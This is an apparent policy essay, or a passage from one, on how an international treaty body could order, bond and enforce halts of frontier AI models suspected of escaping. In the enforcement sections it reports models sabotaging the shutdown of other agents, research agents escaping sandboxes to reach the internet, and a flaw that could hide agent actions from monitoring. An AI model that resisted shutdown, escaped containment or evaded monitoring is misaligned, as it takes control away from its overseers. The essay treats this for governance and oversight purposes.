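The calculation can justify a halt on almost no evidence if the alleged loss is large enough. Suppose State A had so little evidence that the chance of a breach was one in a million. If it claimed a loss of 2 million units, the expected loss would be 2, and the rule would support a halt. State A can always claim a larger loss, and no developer could refute it.

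One reply is that halting the model could also cause enormous losses. There is a tiny chance that it would let a more careless rival take the lead, or leave a power grid without a tool that would have found a fatal flaw. Nobody can estimate the chance of disaster on either side to within a factor of a thousand, so the comparison would depend on which side could imagine the worse outcome.

An inquiry is also a poor guide when a breach is very unlikely to begin with. If the chance of a breach is one in a million and inspectors wrongly confirm 1% of false accusations, only about one confirmation in 10,000 would be correct. The halt would cost money and still leave the body with almost no idea whether there had been a breach.

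A body should not ignore every small probability, however. People insure against 5% risks, and a body that waited until a catastrophe was likely would sometimes wait too long. It should require specific evidence of a breach before doing any calculation. For a full halt, that evidence should meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "adequate evidence" standard, which requires a good deal more than a 5% chance.

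With the example's figures, that threshold would block some halts worth ordering. It is still justified, because an accuser can raise the apparent probability of a breach to 5% with one anonymous message, and the losses from a halt are easy to underestimate. At 5%, the body can use less disruptive measures, such as preserving logs, inspecting them and blocking large transfers. Those measures would fail against a real breach that moved faster than the inspectors, and the parties to a treaty with this threshold have to accept that risk.

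### What a mistaken halt costs

The best real case for estimating lost revenue is the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted 18 days. A developer that lost all its sales for that long would lose 4.9% of its annual revenue, or about $490 million for every $10 billion. The table applies this calculation to an assumed company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The other rows use the renewal dates proposed for the treaty body's orders.

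| Length of halt | Share of annual revenue | Most the company could lose in sales |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.8% | $0.4 billion |
| 14 days | 3.8% | $1.9 billion |
| 18 days | 4.9% | $2.5 billion |
| 28 days | 7.7% | $3.8 billion |

These are upper bounds on sales lost during the halt, and the true figure for Anthropic must have been much lower. The order covered only two models, both three days old, so customers could keep using the company's other models. A halted model also costs less to run.

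Even the full loss of sales would overstate the harm to society. If a customer pays a competitor for the same work, the halted developer's loss is largely the competitor's gain. Posner similarly said that the court should not count everything lost by shareholders of the stapler company, which filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. Bankruptcy mostly distributes the losses of a business that has already failed, so only the costs that bankruptcy adds, such as the work of lawyers and accountants, were a true loss.

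On the other hand, revenue leaves out harm that outlasts the halt, such as the loss of a customer who signs a three-year contract with a rival during it. It also leaves out customers' losses beyond the price they would have paid. A small firm that pays $200 a month for a model may lose a $20,000 order because it cannot finish the work without it. The security teams using Mythos 5 went without it for at least 14 days, and if an attacker had broken into one of their systems in that time, the damage would not have appeared in Anthropic's accounts.

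If the halt in the worked example cost the assumed company's full $2.5 billion, one unit would be $2.5 billion and the irreversible loss would be $100 billion. The halt would then make sense only if the escape could plausibly do damage on the order of $100 billion. State A should have to explain how the escape could do that much damage, since a copy sitting unused on a single known server would not.

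The developer is the party most likely to be compensated for a mistaken halt. In the stapler case, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond against the manufacturer's losses in case the injunction proved wrong. The manufacturer would have had to prove those losses and could have recovered at most $5 million. A developer's customers would usually have no claim on such a bond, and neither would a hospital or a small firm in another country. They too can lose from a mistaken halt, but they have no say in whether the body orders it. The independent expert who advises the duty judge should therefore list the main groups that depend on the model, and the judge should weigh their losses before deciding.

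## Testing whether the request is a weapon against a rival

A halted developer loses sales, and some of them go to its competitors. A competitor can therefore profit from a halt even if the accusation behind it later fails, because no ruling can give the developer back the lost weeks. A weak lawsuit usually gains the claimant nothing, but a claimant who also asks for an interim order can get the delay before losing the case.

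Different requesters hope to gain different things. A rival company may want customers, or time to catch up. A rival state may want the same for its own companies, and an official finding it can use to embarrass the other side. A government in a dispute with a domestic company may gain no sales, but it can punish the company or force concessions from it.

A competitor's complaint can be self-interested and still true. Competitors watch each other closely and employ people who can recognise an escaped model, so the treaty body would lose some of its best-informed witnesses if it ignored every complaint from them.

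### Musk's request against OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. He asked a federal court in California to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while his lawsuit against it continued. OpenAI accused him of trying to slow down a competitor. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said it was a "stretch" for Musk to claim irreparable harm (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025). On 4 March she refused the injunction because he had not shown that he was likely to win (Fortune, 2025).

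She could reach that decision without settling why Musk had sued. One of his main claims depended on whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, which she called a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also mentioned evidence that Musk had once considered making OpenAI a for-profit company himself. This evidence is awkward for him, but it doesn't make the conversion lawful. The legal scholar Joseph Grundfest read her opinion as accepting that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

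The judge instead offered Musk an early trial, in the autumn of 2025, because of the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do, Courthouse News reported. An early trial is very useful to a plaintiff who wants an answer, but not to one who wants a delay. The treaty body could similarly refuse a halt but send inspectors at once. This works only if the answer comes before the harm does, which is more likely with a corporate restructuring than with a model that is copying itself.

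### The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

In a second dispute, a court did rule on motive. In 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

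The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barring defence contractors from doing business with it. No US company had publicly received that label before, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The laws behind the label are meant to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration.

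Anthropic could still serve everyone else under these measures, so they did not halt a model. But the government acted on an unproven danger before giving the company a chance to respond, which raises the same question about motive. Anthropic alleged that the government was retaliating against it for its views on AI safety. The government said it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

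Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, writing that the stated reasons appeared to be "pretextual" (Breaking Defense, *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

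Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it *would* have done the same without them, and proof that it *could* have done so was not enough. Lin considered several kinds of evidence:

- The government acted the day after Amodei's statement, and announced the measures before it had begun the formal process for making the designation.
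- Its memorandum justifying the designation complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- The ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military.
- Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Soon after the designation, an official told the company that a deal was "very close".

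The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought it had wanted both a deal and a public example. Continued talks fit either account, so her finding depends more on the timing and the memorandum's wording.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute gave the best reason to doubt the ruling. He argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty armed forces face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That concern could be real even if the officials who raised it were also angry.

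Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one on 25 September. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without hostile intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Such a broad definition makes it easier for an accuser to find a lawful reason for something it already wanted to do, because it has to prove less about the target.

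Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing.

The June order against Fable 5 came while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, but the timing is weak evidence that the government was singling out Anthropic. Two weeks later, Ghaffary and Eastland reported, OpenAI also limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

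Two courts examined much the same events and disagreed about retaliation, and Lin's final ruling took six months. A treaty body with three days cannot expect to determine an accuser's motive, but it can treat the kinds of evidence Lin used as warning signs. If a request is much broader than the alleged danger warrants, or the accuser is still buying the model it calls dangerous, the body should check the facts more carefully before ordering anything.

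### Requests between states

Suspicion is stronger between rival states. In a May 2025 interview with The New York Times, US Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would also pause if the United States did, and worried that Americans would end up dependent on Chinese AI. Chinese officials have long described American limits on chip exports as an attempt to hold back China's development. Either government could therefore dismiss a request for a halt as a trick to get ahead. It may sincerely believe this, but a government hiding an escape could make the same accusation just as usefully, and the accusation has no bearing on whether a particular model copied itself.

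Cases at the International Court of Justice offer some evidence of how states behave when interim orders become more valuable, as the Court's orders did after its LaGrand judgment of 2001. In *The LaGrand effect*, Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026) compared requests for them before and after that judgment in all 164 disputes between states brought to the Court from 1947 to 2024. They counted each requested measure separately, since a state can ask for several at once.

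| | Before 2001 | After 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a request | 33 of 100 | 27 of 64 |
| Average number of measures requested in those cases | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Cases with a request in which the Court ordered at least one measure | 13 of 33 | 18 of 27 |
| Measures ordered that nobody had requested | 23 | 10 |

The share of cases in which states asked the Court for interim orders rose from 33% to 42%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. When they did ask, the number of measures they requested per case doubled, which is very unlikely to be chance.

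In response, the Court became more likely to order something but less likely to add measures of its own. In disputes that involved neither armed hostilities nor an imminent threat to life, the chance that it would refuse a requested measure rose by about 30 percentage points, and the chance that it would grant one in full fell by about 15. In cases about a threat to life, its decisions on requested measures hardly changed. A state that wants a rival's AI model halted would therefore have a strong incentive to describe the case as a threat to life.

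None of this proves that LaGrand caused the changes. Saengkrai and Yüksel note that states now use specialist law firms, which may routinely ask for interim measures. Some of the extra refusals may also reflect longer and weaker lists of requests rather than stricter judges.

The study identifies two reasons why a weak request can be worth making. The Court has never penalised a state for a failed one, and a state that obtains an interim order can lose the main case but still win a ruling that the other side broke the order. In 2024 the Court found that Ukraine had not proved that Russia's ban on the Crimean Tatars' representative body was racial discrimination, but ruled that Russia had broken the 2017 interim order by keeping the ban. State A could similarly fail to prove an escape and still win a ruling that State B had disobeyed an order to halt. The treaty body can't remove this incentive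 entirely, because states must obey interim orders even if the accusation turns out to be wrong. It can at least say clearly in such a ruling that it found no escape.

### Filtering out abusive requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. This takes a three-quarters majority, or at least 31 of the 41 members, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state can vote. If the Council later concludes that the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection, it must consider whether that state should pay some of the costs.

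This filter favours the accuser. That is reasonable for an inspection, which can clear an innocent state. A halt does much more damage, so the default should be no halt unless an independent judge approves one. The costs rule would not deter anyone from seeking a halt. If an inspection team cost $1 million, a rival that gained $90 million from the halt would still pay.

### How large a bond would have to be

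Courts can make the requester put more money at risk. In US federal courts, Rule 65(c) requires security, such as the distributor's bond in the stapler case. English courts normally accept the requester's promise to pay, called an undertaking in damages, though they can ask for a guarantee to back it.

Suppose that a halt earns a rival company $5 million a day and lasts 18 days, as the order against Fable 5 did. The rival gains $90 million and keeps it whatever happens later. If it knows that its accusation is false, and the body discovers this half the time, it loses the bond half the time. The bond deters the rival only if half of it is more than $90 million, so it must exceed $180 million. In general,

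bond > daily gain × days halted ÷ chance of exposure

| Length of halt | Rival's gain | Bond if exposure is 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $15 million | $150 million | $30 million | $17 million |
| 18 days | $90 million | $900 million | $180 million | $100 million |
| 28 days | $140 million | $1.4 billion | $280 million | $156 million |

A shorter halt and a better inspection reduce the necessary bond from $180 million to $17 million. The proposed three-day limit on a first order would therefore also help protect against abuse.

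The real gain could be much larger than $5 million a day. The assumed $50 billion company could lose $2.5 billion in sales in 18 days. If one rival captured a tenth of those sales at little extra cost, it would gain about $250 million, and the bond would have to exceed $500 million.

### Who could afford to complain

A university laboratory or a small country could not deposit $180 million. Saengkrai and Yüksel cite research showing that weaker states increasingly use the International Court of Justice against stronger ones. A bond of that size would deter most of those weaker states.

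A large bond might deter even a complainant who can afford it. Suppose an honest outsider with no AI business believes that a model has escaped, but sees a 10% chance that the body will wrongly conclude the outsider lied. With a $180 million bond, the outsider's expected loss is $18 million, and it gains no profit from the halt to offset this. The dishonest rival breaks even at the same bond, so a bond just large enough to deter the rival deters the honest outsider more.

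English judges faced a small version of this problem in *Allen v Jambo Holdings* (1980). A widow on legal aid sued over her husband's death and asked the court to keep the defendants' aircraft in England. Her promise to pay damages was worth very little, but the Court of Appeal decided that her poverty was not a reason to deny her the order.

A bond also does little to deter governments. Rule 65(c) exempts the US government from posting one, and a government that wants to punish a company may not mind paying.

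### What could replace the bond

The treaty body could ask for a deposit only from a requester that competes with the targeted developer, or from a state whose companies do. Every requester would have to disclose such interests, including any investment that would gain if the developer's shares fell. Requesters who owe no deposit would swear to their facts and face a penalty only if they knowingly lied.

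Innocent developers would still need compensation, which could come from a fund that every large developer pays into in proportion to its revenue. This would spread the cost of mistaken halts across the industry that creates the risk, and the complainant's wealth would no longer matter. The fund would not deter liars, so the penalty for knowingly false claims would still be necessary.

Independently confirming the evidence is the best protection because it works whatever the requester's motive. In the invented case, the treaty body could get the traffic logs directly from the cloud provider, so that State A could not edit them. It could also question the insider without State A present. If the evidence holds up, State A's reasons for complaining matter much less. The body's own expert should also decide how broad the halt needs to be, since a requester with a commercial motive will tend to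 ask for more than the danger requires.

The last option is to bind the requester too. In 20 of its decisions on individual measures since 2001, up from eight before, the International Court of Justice divided the burden between the parties differently from what the applicant had requested. For example, it restrained both parties when the applicant had asked it to restrain one. If State A argued that any model this capable is too dangerous to run, the treaty body could halt State A's comparable models on the same terms. State A would then gain no lead from the halt, which would address the worry in Washington and Beijing that a pause helps the other side.

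Pausing the models of State A, the complainant, would be unfair if it had accused its rival of one transfer on one night, because nothing would suggest that State A's own models had escaped. The body could still require State A's developers to preserve the same records and accept the same inspections. Reciprocal orders would not deter a complaint from a state with no AI companies, which might be acting on behalf of an ally.

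In the invented case, State A should not have to deposit anything for the preservation order or the inspection, since neither takes customers from State B's developer. If State A still wants a full halt, the duty judge could ask why a block on large transfers would not be enough. A state that fears another escape should be able to explain how continued sales would make one more likely. If State A can only say that the developer should not be earning money while under suspicion, the judge should refuse the halt and order the block.

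## Making the halt hold

If the duty judge orders a halt, or only a block on large transfers, somebody still has to carry out the order, and often nobody has the authority to do so. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable way of stopping the system, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those cases, or about 64% of all the incidents, the missing part was legal rather than technical. The figures depend on what Perez counted as a usable stop, but they suggest that an order can fail for legal reasons before anyone tries to shut the system down.

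### Who can stop the machines

The times below are rough estimates for a willing party that already knows which machines to stop.

| | What it can stop | Time needed | Whose law applies | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training runs, its service and its agents' accounts | Minutes to days | The state where it is based, and others where it does business | Logs, inspectors, requests sent to the model |
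| Cloud provider | Machines that a customer rents | Minutes | Its home state and the state where the machines are | Billing and network records |
| Data-centre operator | Power and cables to particular machines | Minutes to hours | The state where the building is | Power meters, a visit |
| Chip maker | Future deliveries and software updates | Weeks to months | Its home state, including export rules | Shipping records |
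| Network operator | Traffic to and from known addresses | Minutes to hours | The state where the network runs | Test connections |
| State | Anything its companies or police can reach on its territory | Hours to weeks | Its own law and the treaty | Reports, inspectors |

The developer should usually receive the order first, because it can end a training run or shut down its service directly. But even a willing developer can be slow. OpenAI, for example, needed six days to stop the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

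The model may also be able to interfere with the software meant to stop it. Ben Bergen, who studies deception in AI at UC San Diego, warned that an agent might decide to turn off the kill switch before carrying out its instructions, according to KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026). *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 paper by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues, tested whether 17 models would interfere when someone shut down another AI agent. Financial Express reports that the models interfered in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These laboratory tests don't show that a model would resist a real shutdown, but they are a good reason for a developer to have a second way to stop the model that no agent can alter, such as a person unplugging a network cable.

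A cloud provider can disconnect rented machines without the developer's help. It knows who pays for them and how much data they send, but it usually doesn't look at what its customers run, and encryption may prevent it from looking. It can therefore obey an order to disconnect 12 listed machines much more easily than an order to disconnect every machine running a certain model.

The data-centre operator may own only the building and rent space to other companies. It can cut the power, but this erases working memory that investigators may need. Disconnecting the machines from the network first is better, because it stops them from sending out another copy of the AI system and keeps their memory intact.

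Chip makers and network operators have less control than they might seem to. A chip maker normally cannot switch off a processor it has already sold, though it can refuse to deliver the next shipment. A network operator can block an address, but a copy of the AI system may move to another.

A state can give orders to all of these companies, though generally only on its own territory. The same limit affects Florida's motion against OpenAI. The state also needs a law that authorizes the orders. California Assembly staff noted in 2025 that the draft of Senate Bill 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to have that ability. In Congress, the Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security use it, but The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reported in September that the bill had stalled. A newer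 bill, the FRONTIER Act, also contains an emergency shutdown power, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

A treaty should therefore require each member to pass a shutdown law before any complaint arises. The law should name an official who can give orders to developers, cloud providers, data centres and network operators at any hour.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The laboratories' own pauses give some idea of what a developer can stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first, in August, when the company paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. These measures applied to training, so customers could still use models already released.

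Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Lower-risk training could continue.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

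OpenAI still ran some agents before the restart to test whether they could break out of its strengthened defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. The company then fixed the flaws. A strict halt would have prevented these useful tests, but the tests also recreated the danger that had led to the pause. An order could allow such tests on a replica of the company's network with no physical link to the outside.

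Outsiders could verify very little of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No independent body appears to have confirmed when training stopped or started. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

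OpenAI cited the pause in training in its reply, but training resumed three days after Florida filed its motion. A judge who relied on the pause might not have known that it had ended.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. This pause should be easier to check than OpenAI's because METR's evaluators are already embedded at Anthropic, though their job would have to include checking it.

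Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that pauses alone is the only one to lose time, and it can end the pause when that loss becomes too great. Under a binding order, the developer would no longer decide the scope of the pause or the restart date.

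### From a training run to an unknown copy

A training run is the easiest target for an order. It uses thousands of chips in a few known buildings, and engineers can save a checkpoint, stop the run and later restart from the same point. The developer loses time but keeps most of the work. Inspectors can use a power meter to check that the chips have stopped. If 50,000 chips each draw one kilowatt, stopping them should reduce consumption by about 50 megawatts. The meter would not show whether the developer had moved the work elsewhere, so inspectors should also ask cloud providers what the developer has rented.

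A hosted model stays on servers the developer controls while customers send it requests. Closing the service cuts every customer off at once, as happened with Fable 5. Anyone with an account can then check whether the model still answers. If cloud companies also sell access to it, the order must cover them too. An outside test would not reveal employees using the model privately, so inspectors would need the internal logs.

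An order that stops a developer from publishing suspect weights is far more useful than an order to recall them. Once the weights are published, the developer can take the file off its website but can't retrieve the copies that people have downloaded. If 10,000 people had the file and 99% obeyed an order to delete it, 100 would still have it and could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An order could require download sites to remove the file and cloud providers to refuse to run it, but people with suitable hardware could still run it themselves.

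Copies on unidentified computers are the hardest to stop. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Even a good search may miss some copies. If ten cloud providers each had one copy and a 90% chance of finding and removing it, and their searches were independent, the chance of removing all ten would be only about 35%. Any copy that remained might start spreading again.

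RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what governments could do if such copies had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three extreme options:

- An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which could damage electronics over a wide area.
- A shutdown of the global internet.
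- A specialised AI system that would fight the rogue one.

None of the three would be reliable, and all could cause catastrophic collateral damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025). A pulse or an internet shutdown would also disrupt the hospitals and power grids that governments were trying to protect. No court could justify any of these measures on an unproven allegation, because using one by mistake would do far more harm than a mistaken halt.

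RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was working out who was responsible. The treaty body would also need to find the copies, and it has the best chance of doing so while they are still on a few machines with identifiable owners.

### How often states obey the International Court of Justice

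State B might refuse to pass on an order. The International Court of Justice has long dealt with this problem, since it can bind states but cannot force them to act. Gapsa (2022), drawing on Lando's work, distinguishes compliance from enforcement, which requires a body with the power to coerce.

States have complied in substance with the Court's provisional measures in only about half of cases since 2001, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). Beamguard gives a similar figure and says the rate is falling. States obey the Court's final judgments much more often. One likely reason is that provisional measures now often concern wars and other ongoing conflicts, where states have the most to lose by obeying. A government that regards its leading AI model as vital to national security would also have a strong reason to refuse an interim order, though the 50% figure is not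 a forecast for AI.

In *Ukraine v. Russia*, Russia gave its reasons for not complying with the Court's 2022 order to suspend its military operations. Gapsa correctly argues that such one-sided explanations do not change the law, but the law had no effect on the fighting.

*South Africa v. Israel* shows a different weakness, vague wording. In part of its 2024 order, the Court told Israel to "take all measures within its power", and observers asked which military or administrative steps that required. Völkerrechtsblog lists Israel with Russia and Myanmar among the states whose non-compliance has hurt the Court's reputation, while Israel maintains that it has acted lawfully. Vagueness makes such disagreements harder to resolve. An AI order should list the machines, the deadline and the proof that the treaty body will accept.

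States have been much more willing to file reports. According to Völkerrechtsblog, they have submitted a compliance report every time the Court ordered one. Myanmar, for example, filed 12 reports totalling almost 1,600 pages in a case about the treatment of the Rohingya, and the Court published them in January 2026. Under a rule in force since February, the Court must normally publish at least part of any report it requests, though it can decide otherwise if a party objects.

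Myanmar's reports show that a state can meet every filing deadline and still disobey the main order. The treaty body could make reporting more useful by dividing the halt into small tasks and requiring evidence for each, because a false power reading is easier to expose than a false claim that a government did everything it could. State B, for example, might have to send a power reading within six hours and a cloud provider's confirmation within 12.

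According to Beamguard, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea already requires reports, and it arranged for experts to assess them in the MOX Plant dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights holds compliance hearings, can adjust its orders and helps states carry them out. That help would suit a government that wanted to obey but had nobody who understood the developer's systems.

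### When a permanent member refuses

The International Court of Justice can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, though it rarely does. The Council can impose binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, including the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua won against it at the Court.

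Article 94(2) of the UN Charter lets a state ask the Security Council to act when its opponent disobeys a "judgment", which arguably does not include provisional measures. The Council could still act under its general powers over international peace, but a permanent member could veto those resolutions too.

Beamguard attributes 15 of the Court's 26 most recent provisional measures to the Council's paralysis or lack of interest. The deadlock that leads states to seek an order can also prevent anyone from enforcing it. Beamguard suggests that the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could supervise compliance automatically. That would bring publicity and political pressure, but the Assembly generally can't impose binding sanctions. The AI treaty therefore needs consequences that its own members can apply.

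### Shutdown drills and duties on cloud providers

Under California's proposal, independent bodies would test developers' shutdown procedures periodically and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan. The procedures would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, and developers would coordinate them with cloud providers.

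A useful drill would be unannounced. The inspector would record when the order was given and when the last process stopped, then look for programs that had restarted by themselves. Running the drill in one data centre while others served customers would limit disruption. The drill should also test physical disconnection, since a model that recognises a drill might cooperate and then behave differently in a real emergency.

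Passing a few drills proves less than it seems to. A developer that passed 12 monthly drills in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. A failed drill may be more valuable because it can reveal a specific problem, such as nobody on the night shift having the necessary password.

The testers also need to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The governor's panel suggests licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign their work. A treaty could do the same, so that a developer could not choose a lenient auditor.

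Cloud providers should have to verify who rents large numbers of AI chips, keep staff on call who can isolate machines within an hour, and save the machines' memory before wiping them. A provider that obeys an order in good faith should not owe its customer damages, because otherwise its lawyers may advise it to wait. The duty should apply only to machines that the order lists, because a general duty to search for dangerous models would encourage providers to monitor every customer. None of this would help with a copy of the system on stolen or privately owned machines.

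### Chips that report what they are doing

Some proposals would build verification into the chips. The simplest would check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This check could reveal that a developer had moved its chips out of a declared data centre, but not what the chips were running.

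A chip could also sign a record of the program it had loaded, which inspectors could compare with the suspect model's fingerprint. But the two would not match if the model's weights had been compressed, and the system would not cover chips already in use. If owners replaced a quarter of their remaining older chips each year, 56% of the original older chips would still be running after two years.

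The strongest version would make each chip stop unless it regularly received a signed licence. Refusing to renew the licence would halt the chip wherever it was, even if its owner objected. But anyone who stole the signing key might also be able to switch off the chips that hospitals and banks use. Few governments would buy chips that a foreign rival could disable, and some might build their own without the feature. The case for chips that help verify a halt is therefore much stronger than the case for chips that impose one.

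### Making refusal cost more than compliance

The treaty could require its members to block a suspect model if State B refused to halt it, but that might not be enough. The assumed company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose up to $137 million a day in a complete halt. If treaty members other than State B accounted for 40% of its sales, their block would cost it only $55 million a day. The company would lose less by refusing than by complying, at least at first. A block would have to last 45 days to cost as much as an 18-day halt.

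The block should therefore continue until State B complies, and expand if State B keeps refusing. After a week, for example, members could stop supplying the developer with new chips and cloud services. The measures should begin automatically unless a large majority of members votes against them, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons. Otherwise State B's allies could prevent them by doing nothing.

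State B might leave the treaty if the penalties are harsh, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A clause could keep existing orders in force after a withdrawal, though State B might ignore the clause too. The treaty would work best against a state whose companies need foreign customers and chips, and worst against one that could supply itself.

### Who should control the switch

A shutdown system can be dangerous even when the law behind it is good. If one command could stop every large model, attackers would try to steal access to that command, and a mistake could cut off many services at once. Separate controls at each developer and provider would be slower but safer. Two officials from different bodies should have to approve a complete halt, while one official could order a few machines disconnected.

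Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a related criticism of Amodei's proposals for AI legislation. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that the regulator is their single point of failure, because Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control a kill switch. He also fears that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules to keep out competitors. The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, which one court found to be retaliation, make his concern about officials hard to dismiss. The FRONTIER Act could add to that concern, since it would give enforcement to an official chosen by the Commerce Secretary and, according to thezvi, exclude the department's own AI testing center.

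Under the treaty, the treaty body should issue the order, State B's own officials should direct the developer to carry it out, and independent inspectors should verify the result. This division of roles answers part of the sovereignty objection, because no foreign official would operate machines in State B. State B could still refuse, but giving the treaty body direct control over every developer's computers would be more dangerous.

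In the invented case, the cloud provider that supplied the traffic logs could act first if it also hosts the receiving machines. It could disconnect them within minutes and save their memory. An inspector could then confirm that they are offline by trying to connect to them. State B would have to order the developer to block large transfers, which an inspector could check by trying to send a large dummy file. If the receiving machines had already forwarded the weights to another company, the treaty body would need that company's government to act too.
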